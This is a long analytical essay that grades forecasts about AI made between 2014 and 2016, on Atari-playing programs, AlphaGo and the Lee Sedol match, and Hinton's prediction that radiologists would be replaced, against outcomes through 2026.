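In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) worked around the exploration problem by starting the program from points that people had reached in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. From some of those points, the next reward was close enough to find by chance. The program scored substantially higher than earlier learning programs, but the method requires a person to play first.

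Also in 2016, a DeepMind group gave its program a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen, even when the game awarded no points. The program reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 finally beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual collection. It combined rewards for novelty with a memory of what had happened earlier in a game. Another component, which *Learning to Play* (2026) calls a meta-controller, adjusted how much the program explored and how far ahead it valued points. Mnih, who had mentioned exploration, and The Guardian, which had mentioned memory, had therefore each identified part of what the earlier player lacked. The "long-term planning" that several reporters mentioned is harder to grade, since Agent57 does not work out sequences of future moves as a chess program does.

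MIT Technology Review called Agent57 more versatile than earlier game players because it could learn 57 tasks, but it still learned each game separately. Its slowest success, a skiing game, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed. The Slashdot commenter who had warned of centuries was too pessimistic, but he was right that learning could require a very large amount of play. That much play also counts against Hassabis's description of such systems as "more human-like in the way they learn", since DeepMind's human players had practised each game for about two hours.

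### Cars, holidays and search results

In February 2015 DeepMind's researchers and other experts made a number of forecasts about what would come next. These are the ones specific enough to compare with later events:

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind will "crack" StarCraft and Civilization at some point | Its AlphaStar reached the top StarCraft league in 2019; no similar result for Civilization | Partly right |
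| A program that masters driving in a video game could be used in self-driving cars | Driverless taxis operate, but companies developed them with real driving data and purpose-built simulators | Wrong about the route |
| A scaled-up system might plan and book a whole trip to Europe | AI agents can do much of this, using language models | Partly right |
| The technology could improve weather forecasts | DeepMind's models did, by learning from past weather records | Right about the use, wrong about the method |
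| Robots could learn by interacting with their surroundings | They did, slowly and mostly in laboratories at first | Right |

Nathan Sprague of James Madison University, who had built his own version of DQN, made the last forecast. About five years later, The Independent's *Google robot teaches itself to walk without human help* described a robot that learned to walk in a few hours, though its makers still hoped to get the method working outside the laboratory. Sprague's forecast was more modest than Hassabis's forecast about cars, and it has proved more accurate.

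Hassabis also told Jacobson that his team was already trying out parts of the algorithm to improve Google's search and mobile apps. Deep learning did transform both, but mainly through networks that learned from text and users' clicks. Kumaran and Hassabis gave the backpacking trip as an example of "any kind of complex task" that a future Google app might complete. DQN provided little support for this, because it needs a score and a world it can restart millions of times. A holiday has no score, and a program cannot book millions of trips to learn what travellers like.

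Reinforcement learning became widely useful once researchers found other sources of reward. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a second network to predict the answers. They then used its predictions as the reward. Some of the experiments used Atari games. OpenAI later applied the same idea to language models, and it helped to produce ChatGPT in 2022. The reasoning models of late 2024 were rewarded for right answers, which software can often check automatically in mathematics and programming. These systems follow the general approach of 2013, but most do not use its algorithm, which estimated Q-values.

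*Machines master classic video games without being told the rules*, a 2015 article by a computer scientist in The Conversation, doubted that deep learning would be as good at high-level reasoning, such as proving difficult mathematical theorems, as it was at video games. This doubt was reasonable about DQN, which could not plan a route through Ms. Pac-Man's maze, but wrong about deep learning, as the proofs of autumn 2026 show. The article also predicted a backlash within a few years, when the technology would fail to meet investors' expectations. Critics did appear, but investors continued to fund the technology.

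Koch expected such algorithms to get better and better at "specific tasks in narrowly defined niches". That was a good forecast for the next few years of game-playing programs, including AlphaGo, but a poor one for the language models that followed.

Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had warned in 2014 that AI risked "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. Hassabis told Choi that he agreed there were risks, but that any technology worth worrying about was still "many many decades away". Musk's warning is too vague to grade, because he did not say what would count as seriously dangerous. Hassabis's reply is easier to grade by his own test of whether the technology was worth worrying about. In May 2023, eight years later, he signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics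 and nuclear war.

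## AlphaGo and the forecasts for Go, 2014–2016

In March 2016 a DeepMind program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind, until then known for its Atari player, had announced only six weeks earlier that AlphaGo could beat a professional. The Go forecasts are the best of these years to grade, because professionals, computer scientists, hobbyists and hundreds of members of forecasting sites made predictions before the match, some with probabilities. Most people who knew the game well expected Lee to win, while the largest forecasting crowd made AlphaGo a moderate favourite.

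### Why search was not enough

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A chess program lists its possible moves, the replies, the replies to those, and so on, then scores the positions where it stops. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives chess about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and Go about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 35⁸⁰ possible games of chess, a number with 124 digits, and 250¹⁵⁰ possible games of Go, a number with 360 digits.

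Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who had worked on Go programs for years, thought that nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position, and that this was a bigger problem than the size of the game tree. In chess, adding up the value of the pieces gives a decent first estimate. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, which may not be clear until much later in the game.

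From about 2005, programmers worked around this problem with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many times. If random games that begin with move A end in a win 73 per cent of the time, and those that begin with move B only 54 per cent, A is probably better. By 2014 a program called Crazy Stone had used this method to beat a top professional, but only with a head start of four stones.

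### What AlphaGo added

DeepMind kept the tree search and trained networks to guide it. A 13-layer *policy network* learned to predict the next move by training on 30 million positions from people's games on an internet server. It predicted 57.0 per cent of moves correctly on new positions, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best published result from other groups. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and trained it to make the moves from its won games more likely. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that simulates 100,000 games before each move.

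A *value network* learned to estimate who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, and it memorised their results. Its error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so they give a network little to learn from. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. The error was now 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, which showed that the network was no longer just memorising results.

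During a game, the search repeatedly follows the move *a* from position *s* with the highest value of

Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* × P(*s*, *a*) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*))

Q is the average result for that move so far in the search, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose two moves look equally good, but the policy network gives one of them 40 per cent and the other 10. The search tries the 40 per cent move first, and after four tries its bonus has fallen below the other's, so the search tries the other move. At the end of each branch, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

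On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It still beat them all when it used only the value network to evaluate positions, but the version that averaged the network's estimates with the results of simulated games won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

### Always ten more years

Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a Go machine of world-champion strength could exist within ten years. His timing was accurate, since AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017.

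But Hsu expected to succeed by brute force, with a machine that examined 100 trillion positions a second, though perhaps a trillion would be enough. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against its first professional opponent than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu had dismissed *selective search*, in which a program considers only the moves that make sense, because it had failed in chess. He said that people are extremely good at recognising patterns and that programs could not imitate them. AlphaGo has a policy network that recognises patterns, and its search is very selective. So Hsu had correctly seen that selective search lacked pattern recognition, but he concluded that Go programs could do without that ability.

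In May 2014 Wired published an article on computer Go, which American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) recommended to players. In it, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, guessed that a computer would beat a top player in ten years. Wired warned that even this might be too optimistic, as Oremus (2016) recalled for Slate in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*. The win came 22 months after the article. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, forecast about a decade too, provided that programs kept gaining about one amateur rank a year. This is a better way to forecast, because readers could check every year whether the condition still held.

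Schaeffer and colleagues predicted in July 2014, correctly but without giving a date, that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best people. They expected this to come from random simulations with a little added knowledge, and did not mention neural networks. They also recommended skipping the evaluation of positions altogether. This advice was half right, since AlphaGo did best when it combined evaluation with simulated games.

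Five months later, in December 2014, public evidence emerged for a shorter estimate. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh had trained a convolutional network to predict experts' moves. MIT Technology Review reported that one of the last bastions of human mastery was "about to fall", in a passage quoted by American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014). The same month, Chris Maddison, David Silver and colleagues wrote that tree search and deep networks could work well together and that both improved with more computing power. Their conclusion, reproduced in the forum post *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*, amounts to a plan for AlphaGo.

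The magazine's forecast was the best of 2014, though it had little evidence behind it. Networks like these won only about one game in nine against the stronger free programs, which were no better than good amateurs. Coulom's estimate of ten years was reasonable in May, but by Christmas anyone who repeated it needed a reason to think the new networks would stop improving.

### The match nobody knew about

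AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. The games took place behind closed doors, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, and AlphaGo won all five. DeepMind kept the result secret until *Nature* published the paper at the end of January 2016.

On 22 December, Adrian (2015) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. They put the probability at about 30 per cent, and at 90 per cent after news of the Fan Hui match came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes these as the figures before and after the match, but the match had ended ten weeks before the question opened. The jump shows how much the forecasters learned from the announcement. When they said 30 per cent, they had no way of knowing that a program capable of beating a professional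 already existed.

Fan had expected to win, and Toby Manning, the British Go Association treasurer who refereed the match, had expected him to win too. Manning told Scientific American, in *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, that players had thought a program of professional strength was another ten years away.

Silver and colleagues wrote that the feat had been thought "at least a decade away", and much of the press repeated this. Of the three works they cite for it, two date from 2000 and 2002, so a decade had already passed. The third is the Wired article, in which Coulom was guessing about a top player, whereas Fan was a professional 2-dan on a scale that runs to 9. People were surprised, as Manning's remark and the Metaculus figures show, but "ten years early" exaggerates the win over Fan. It is roughly fair for the win over Lee, which came eight years ahead of Coulom's guess.

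### Predictions for Seoul

AlphaGo next played Lee in a five-game match that began on 9 March, with a prize of $1 million. Lee told reporters beforehand that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. According to CTV News, he said that AlphaGo had still been a few levels below him in the October games and had not had enough time to improve, although in a year or two the result would be very hard to guess.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who had solved draughts, told Scientific American that he would bet on the human but thought it quite possible that a program would beat the top players "within a year or two". Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 per cent chance of winning. She had been shocked that anyone would challenge a player as strong as Lee Sedol, until she heard more about AlphaGo.

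Go players on the forum Life in 19x19 were more confident in Lee. In Uberdude's (2016) poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 votes were for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". The final count may overstate how many voters expected AlphaGo to win before the match. Uberdude counted only 17 votes for AlphaGo when the first game ended, so some people seem to have voted, or changed their vote, after learning that game's result.

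No bookmaker's odds seem to survive. On the eve of the match, a forum member reported that BitBet, a Bitcoin betting site, was offering even odds, and another warned that the site had suspended its payouts. Uberdude offered to bet £10 on Lee at even odds.

The largest set of numbers comes from Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), which drew 1,224 forecasts from 571 people. The site displays a final crowd forecast of 98 per cent for AlphaGo, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo was already two games up. On 8 March the crowd stood at about 65 per cent, after a fairly steady month, and Metaculus was at 64 per cent.

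Two members whom Good Judgment Open counted as *superforecasters*, its title for people with outstanding records, took the opposite view. One, who posted as Jean-Pierre, first gave AlphaGo a 10 per cent chance, then lowered it to 5. The other gave it 8 per cent.

| Forecast that AlphaGo would win the match | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Pierre | 5% | 0.9025 |
| The other superforecaster | 8% | 0.8464 |
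| Hajin Lee; even odds on BitBet | 50% | 0.25 |
| Good Judgment Open crowd, 8 March | 65% | 0.1225 |
| Good Judgment Open crowd, after two games | 98% | 0.0004 |

Because AlphaGo won, Jean-Pierre's score is (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025.

### What one match can show

A score of 0.9025 is nearly the worst possible, but it does not prove that 5 per cent was a bad forecast, because events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen. If someone gives a 5 per cent chance to each of twenty unrelated events and one occurs, their forecasts are perfectly calibrated and their average score is an excellent 0.0475.

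A single result can count heavily against a confident forecast of the opposite outcome. AlphaGo's win was 13 times as likely if the crowd's 65 per cent was right as it was if Jean-Pierre's 5 per cent was right, so a reader who had trusted both figures equally before the match should trust the crowd's far more after it. The win was only 1.3 times as likely under the crowd's forecast as under Hajin Lee's 50 per cent, so it is little help in choosing between those two.

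The superforecasters may also not have reported their honest beliefs. A user called WJK asked the one who had forecast 8 per cent whether he would bet on Lee at odds of 3 to 2. He agreed that the bet would be a "no-brainer" at his stated probability and said he would be willing to make it, but he declined. He said that the site was technically a game and that part of his 8 per cent was "playing the game". A forecaster who wants the lowest expected Brier score should report his honest belief, but one who wants to finish first on a leaderboard has a reason to exaggerate, because an extreme forecast that proves correct will beat hundreds of sensible ones.

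Jean-Pierre's figure looks sincere. He ranked it among his five surest, out of about fifty, and said he would bet money on it if he were a betting man. He also told WJK not to follow him, because his scores that year had been "awful".

### How a good forecaster got to five per cent

Jean-Pierre gave his reasons at length, and they can be checked one at a time.

He began with rank. Fan would be lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee, he thought, and Fan had taken two games off AlphaGo. (These were informal games, alongside the five official ones.) This was sound as far as it went. On the forum, a member quoted a ratings site that gave Fan a 3 per cent chance in a single game with Lee. Another read off a chart in DeepMind's paper that the strongest version of AlphaGo stood about 250 rating points above Fan. On the usual scale, a player who is *D* points weaker wins with probability

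1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

If Fan had a 3 per cent chance of beating Lee in a single game, the gap between them was about 600 rating points, which puts the October version of AlphaGo some 350 points below Lee. That version would have won about 12 per cent of single games against Lee, and a best-of-five match only a little more than 1 per cent of the time, so a forecast of 5 per cent would have been too high for it.

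AlphaGo had improved since October. Jean-Pierre knew that five months would pass between the matches and allowed for some improvement, but called closing the gap in that time "really ambitious". His main reason was that chess programs, by his count, had taken nine years to go from beating an international master to beating Kasparov. Schaeffer used a similar figure of eight years, counting from when programs regularly beat grandmasters. But a rate taken from one other game is weak evidence, and chess programs had improved in a different way. Hsu's team had to design new processors, and grandmasters helped decide how the program should evaluate positions. DeepMind could improve AlphaGo by training it for longer and on better games.

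AlphaGo's own rate of improvement was a better guide. Uberdude had heard that it played at about amateur 3-dan level in February 2015, and guessed that it had reached 8-dan by October. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with roughly 230 points, which implies a gain of 1,150 points in eight months. Another five months at the same pace would have added about 720 points, twice what AlphaGo needed to draw level with Lee. At half the pace it would have drawn almost exactly level, giving it a 50 per cent chance of winning. The ranks are hearsay and the scales don't match perfectly, but this rough sum takes a few minutes and gives a result close to the forecasts of Hajin Lee and the crowd.

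Schaeffer made a related mistake when he called AlphaGo a child prodigy without much experience. The value network had learned from 30 million games, while a professional who played ten games a day for twenty years would play about 73,000.

Jean-Pierre also relied on Myungwan Kim, a professional who had commented on the October games. Kim found that AlphaGo mistimed moves, and he expected its strength to level off if it kept playing mostly against itself. He judged the games well but was wrong about self-play. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

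He also thought that Fan had not taken the match seriously. He could have checked this in the Scientific American article, which came out before the forecasting question opened. In it, Fan says that losing was very hard, that he had thought he would win, and that after the first game he changed his strategy and fought more.

WJK pressed Jean-Pierre hardest on DeepMind's choice of date. If its researchers thought their chances were as low as 5 per cent, WJK asked, why hadn't they waited until April or May, and why offer a million dollars? Jean-Pierre answered, "I don't want to read too much into the DeepMind team's actions."

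How much the challenge should have raised his forecast depends on how much likelier a team with a winning program was to issue such a challenge than a team with a losing one. A forecast of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. If the challenge was four times as likely from a team with a winning program, the odds become 4 to 19, or 17 per cent. If it was ten times as likely, the forecast rises to 34 per cent. It would have to be 19 times as likely to bring the forecast to 50 per cent.

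A ratio that high would be hard to defend. A million dollars was little money to a company that had paid hundreds of millions for DeepMind, a close defeat would have been good publicity, and IBM had lost to Kasparov in 1996 before winning the rematch. Still, only DeepMind could measure each new version against the one that had beaten Fan, and Silver said publicly that the team had a lot of reputation at stake and would be very disappointed to lose. Ignoring this evidence was an error, but a smaller one than treating the October games as a guide to March.

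A forum member, CutFirstThinkLater, did better on the eve of the match. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* pointed out that the best human players are close in strength, as the best sprinters are close in speed, because they have all come near a biological limit. Nothing would make a program level off at that point, so the match would probably be lopsided, whoever won. This reasoning was good and it held up. CutFirstThinkLater still sided with the majority, who favored Lee, but said an actual bet would go on AlphaGo.

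### Five games

*AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) describes watching the first game with DeepMind's leaders. Near the end, the commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, still called the game "very close", while Demis Hassabis shook his head because he could see the program's own estimate. Lee resigned soon afterwards. The experts in the room could not tell who was winning, which suggests that their opinion of the October games was less reliable than it had seemed in February.

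AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers found the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) called several of AlphaGo's moves that day creative, and Lee later used the same word.

After AlphaGo won the first two games, opinion shifted heavily in its favour. On Metaculus, 73 forecasters answered *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and gave him a 25 per cent chance, or about 9 per cent per game if the games were independent. Lee lost the third game, which settled the match, but won the fourth after a move that AlphaGo had not predicted and answered badly. Silver had allowed for this possibility in January, when he said that humans "have a lot of tricks up their sleeve" that his team could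 not train against. AlphaGo won the fifth game.

### What people took it to mean

Most of the general interpretations came out in January, in response to the Fan Hui result and before the match in Seoul.

Several people said that AlphaGo's methods would work beyond Go. Marginal Revolution's *Go Has Been Broken* (2016) argued that AlphaGo relied more on networks that learned from games than on searching a huge space, and that its techniques were therefore not limited to Go. In Conn's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), Francesca Rossi of IBM judged the techniques general enough for other uses, and Bart Selman saw "tremendous potential" in merging deep learning with search. They were right. AlphaGo's successors learned chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, and DeepMind later applied the combination of deep learning and search to mathematical proofs.

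Selman also thought superhuman Go was now within reach, and Stuart Russell would not predict "that human supremacy will last much longer". Russell's caution was well judged. He said that Fan was much weaker than the world's best players, but also that Fan had not won any of the official games.

Hassabis was more ambitious, telling reporters that the program would make smartphones more helpful in the near future and eventually help scientists with problems like disease and climate modelling. Phones did become more helpful, but not very soon, and mainly through language models. His forecast about science was more accurate. He received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program.

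AlphaFold learned from known protein structures, not through self-play, since predicting a protein's structure involves no opponent. Yet *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (吳, 2026), a retrospective published in Taiwan, says that DeepMind carried the logic of self-play over from the board to proteins. AlphaFold and AlphaGo share deep learning, a team and a company willing to pay for years of research. Even ten years later, the retrospective correctly says that one success led to the other but gives the wrong reason.

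Other writers credited faster machines. *Game over?* (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016), a preview of the match, opened with the doubling of computer speed every two years, a pace that experts said could make machines smarter than humans within decades. Training AlphaGo's networks did need fast chips, but speed contributed little to its success during play. Its largest version used more than twenty times as many chips as the single-machine version and won 77 per cent of the games between them, whereas the single-machine version had beaten older programs 99.8 per cent of the time. The experts' forecast is too vague to be proved wrong before the 2040s, and it looks cautious given the systems of 2026.

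Oremus gave the sceptical view most clearly. He wrote that Go is a closed game, in which both players see the whole board and share a perfectly defined goal, and that "real life is simply not a game in this sense". He rejected Hassabis's description of Go as a microcosm of the real world, and thought no existing algorithm came near a person's mental flexibility. All of this was correct. He also declined to predict that machines would never match it, and named no-limit poker as the next target. A program called Libratus reached that target in January 2017, in the two-player form of the game.

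Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, similarly writes in her retrospective that AlphaGo consisted of fairly standard pieces and that Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end. But she wrote it in a week when AI for mathematics was on people's minds, and mathematics is closed in much the same way, with fixed rules and checkable proofs. Closed problems turned out to include some of the hardest intellectual work that people do, as well as board games.

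The closed-game argument was therefore right about AlphaGo and useful for guessing where its methods would work next. It was a poor guide to AI as a whole, because the next big advance came from predicting text, a task with no winner or loser. It was a mistake to conclude in 2016 either that AlphaGo had brought conversation with machines much closer or that such conversation must be far off.

### A hole in the wall

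Fan said that playing AlphaGo was like playing a wall, because the program was so strong and stable. That described the October games well, but it proved wrong as a general claim about Go programs in 2022, when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it.

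The attacking program's best trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surround KataGo's ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur and a member of the research team, won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help during play. The researchers found that KataGo remained vulnerable even after training on such attacks.

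DeepMind had retired AlphaGo by then, so nobody knows whether it had the same weakness. The result in Seoul still stands, but the discovery narrows what it shows. "Superhuman" accurately described the program's average strength against opponents who play normal Go. Many people also took it to mean that the program understood the game better than they did in every respect, which was wrong even for a closed game like Go.

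In ordinary play, humans have not closed the gap with the best programs. 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, reported from Seoul that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, resigned after 245 moves on 17 July 2026 in the first of three games against KataGo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a human victory, but the significance of such a win depends on its terms, especially any head start. In 2015, even the older program Crazy Stone won nearly a quarter of its games against AlphaGo when given four extra stones.

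### What changed for the players

The people who knew Go best misjudged the match, but some of them forecast its effect on the game very well. Manning said in January 2016 that players would want the software to find their mistakes, as chess players had. Hajin Lee expected people to accept stronger programs and find ways to use them. Both were right, and professionals now routinely train with programs.

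They did not foresee who would gain most. Lee Sedol said in July 2026 that AI had widened the gap between players instead of narrowing it, because the top professionals make better use of it, according to *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), a report in the Seoul daily 서울신문. In August 2026 Lee, who had retired from professional play in 2019, described himself to 연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*, as someone who had also lost his job to AI, and told his audience not to panic.

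## Radiologists and translators: forecasts of 2016

AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol at one board game, but by the autumn of 2016 leading researchers were making forecasts about whole professions. Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Google began to replace its translation software with a neural network, and Andrew Ng gave business managers a rule for guessing which tasks AI could take over.

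Ten years later, radiologists are still in short supply and very well paid. Translators, who need no licence for most of their work, have done less well.

### What Hinton said

Hinton made the remark at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference in Toronto. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him comparing a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. He said people should stop training radiologists now because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them in five years, then added, "it might be ten years". Later accounts, including Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, usually omit the ten-year figure.

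The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers the "extraordinary confidence" of Hinton's statement. Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton shared the stage with Hinton, and nobody objected. Gans himself found the argument compelling.

In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), Hinton remembers the occasion differently, saying it was "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement. Both memories are probably right. Mukherjee's *AI versus MD* (2017) quotes Hinton making the same forecast, again allowing ten years, and adding that he had said it at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well". He therefore made the forecast at least three times and had not simply misspoken.

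Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that software would take over the diagnostic reading of images, a subject on which he was an expert. His advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would no longer need them, which depends on medicine, law and economics. Even the ten years Hinton allowed ended in the autumn of 2026, so the prediction and the advice can now both be judged.

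### Can software read the images better?

The best evidence comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and nearly all are normal. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

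Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, collects the results from the trial's separate reports:

| Measure | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

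Radiologists also had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. The second row counts cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening had missed. It matters because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding harmless growths. The difference in that row could be due to chance. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) designed this part of the trial to test whether AI support was appreciably worse, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports that it was not.

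This is an excellent result for AI, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial compared radiologists who used the software with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show that the software alone would beat them. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested software by itself. It measured the AUC, the chance that the software gives a random woman with cancer a higher score than a random woman without it. The newest version reached 0.928. Three other systems tested on Norwegian data had reached 0.921, 0.925 and 0.928, and the researchers suggest that this may be a ceiling. Among cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, the update raised the share with the top score from 87.1 to 93.5 per cent, but among those that appeared later, the share stayed at about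 45 per cent. The update had not found more of the cancers that people miss, though some of these may not have been visible on the mammogram.

A radiologist also has to recognise whatever else a scan shows. Researchers in India tested general chatbots on 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, trainees 45 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 per cent. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported 51 per cent for Google's new model.

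The second version of the test, in 2026, had 200 cases. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Suppose a radiologist and a model both get 120 cases right with full confidence. If the radiologist answers "I don't know" to the other 80 and the model gets them all wrong with full confidence, the radiologist keeps the points for 120 cases and the model for only 40. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Models released since then may have closed the rest of the gap.

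AI systems still share weaknesses on harder cases. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven systems 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, and the systems passed 21 per cent of the time. Doctors had picked the cases because each contained a trap, so we can infer little from that rate about ordinary scans. But all seven systems missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, which suggests that asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first.

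Hinton's prediction about accuracy was wrong for 2021, except on narrow tests, and is partly right for 2026. Software can match or beat radiologists at finding one common abnormality in one kind of scan, but it had not yet overtaken them on the broader tests above. Some evidence for his prediction appears under headlines that mock it. In September 2026, 新智元 ran the headline *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), announcing both that Hinton had been wrong and that the world's first expert-level general imaging AI had arrived.

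### Counting the radiologists

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is easier to judge. Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times, in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that the radiology staff of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by 55 per cent since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. According to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the field's vacancy rates were at an all-time high. At the 2025 rate, stopping training for five years would have meant about 6,000 fewer new radiologists.

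Mousa puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, up more than 48 per cent since 2015. American consumer prices rose by roughly 36 per cent over the same period, so the real increase was about 9 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives a higher figure of $571,000, but this is another estimate for the same year and doesn't show a further rise.

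The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 per cent over 30 years, or about 0.8 per cent a year, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. This implies that the profession will survive but grow slowly.

Some of the articles mocking Hinton are careless too. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets Hinton's forecast beside a shortage of about 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The missing workers are technologists, who operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was not about them. But Jones also reports that radiologists were still in demand in November 2026, so Hinton's advice was wrong by a wide margin after both five and ten years.

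### Why hospitals kept hiring

John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert in San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

A study of three hospitals in 2012, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, each scan would still need 64 per cent as much radiologist time. A hospital would then need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans had grown by about 56 per cent (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56).

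Growth of that size has happened before. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists worked faster and results came back in about half the time. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 per cent from 2000 to 2008, and Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs.

However, one of Mousa's readers points out that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. The 36 per cent figure does not fit them, and the same calculation is much less reassuring in their case.

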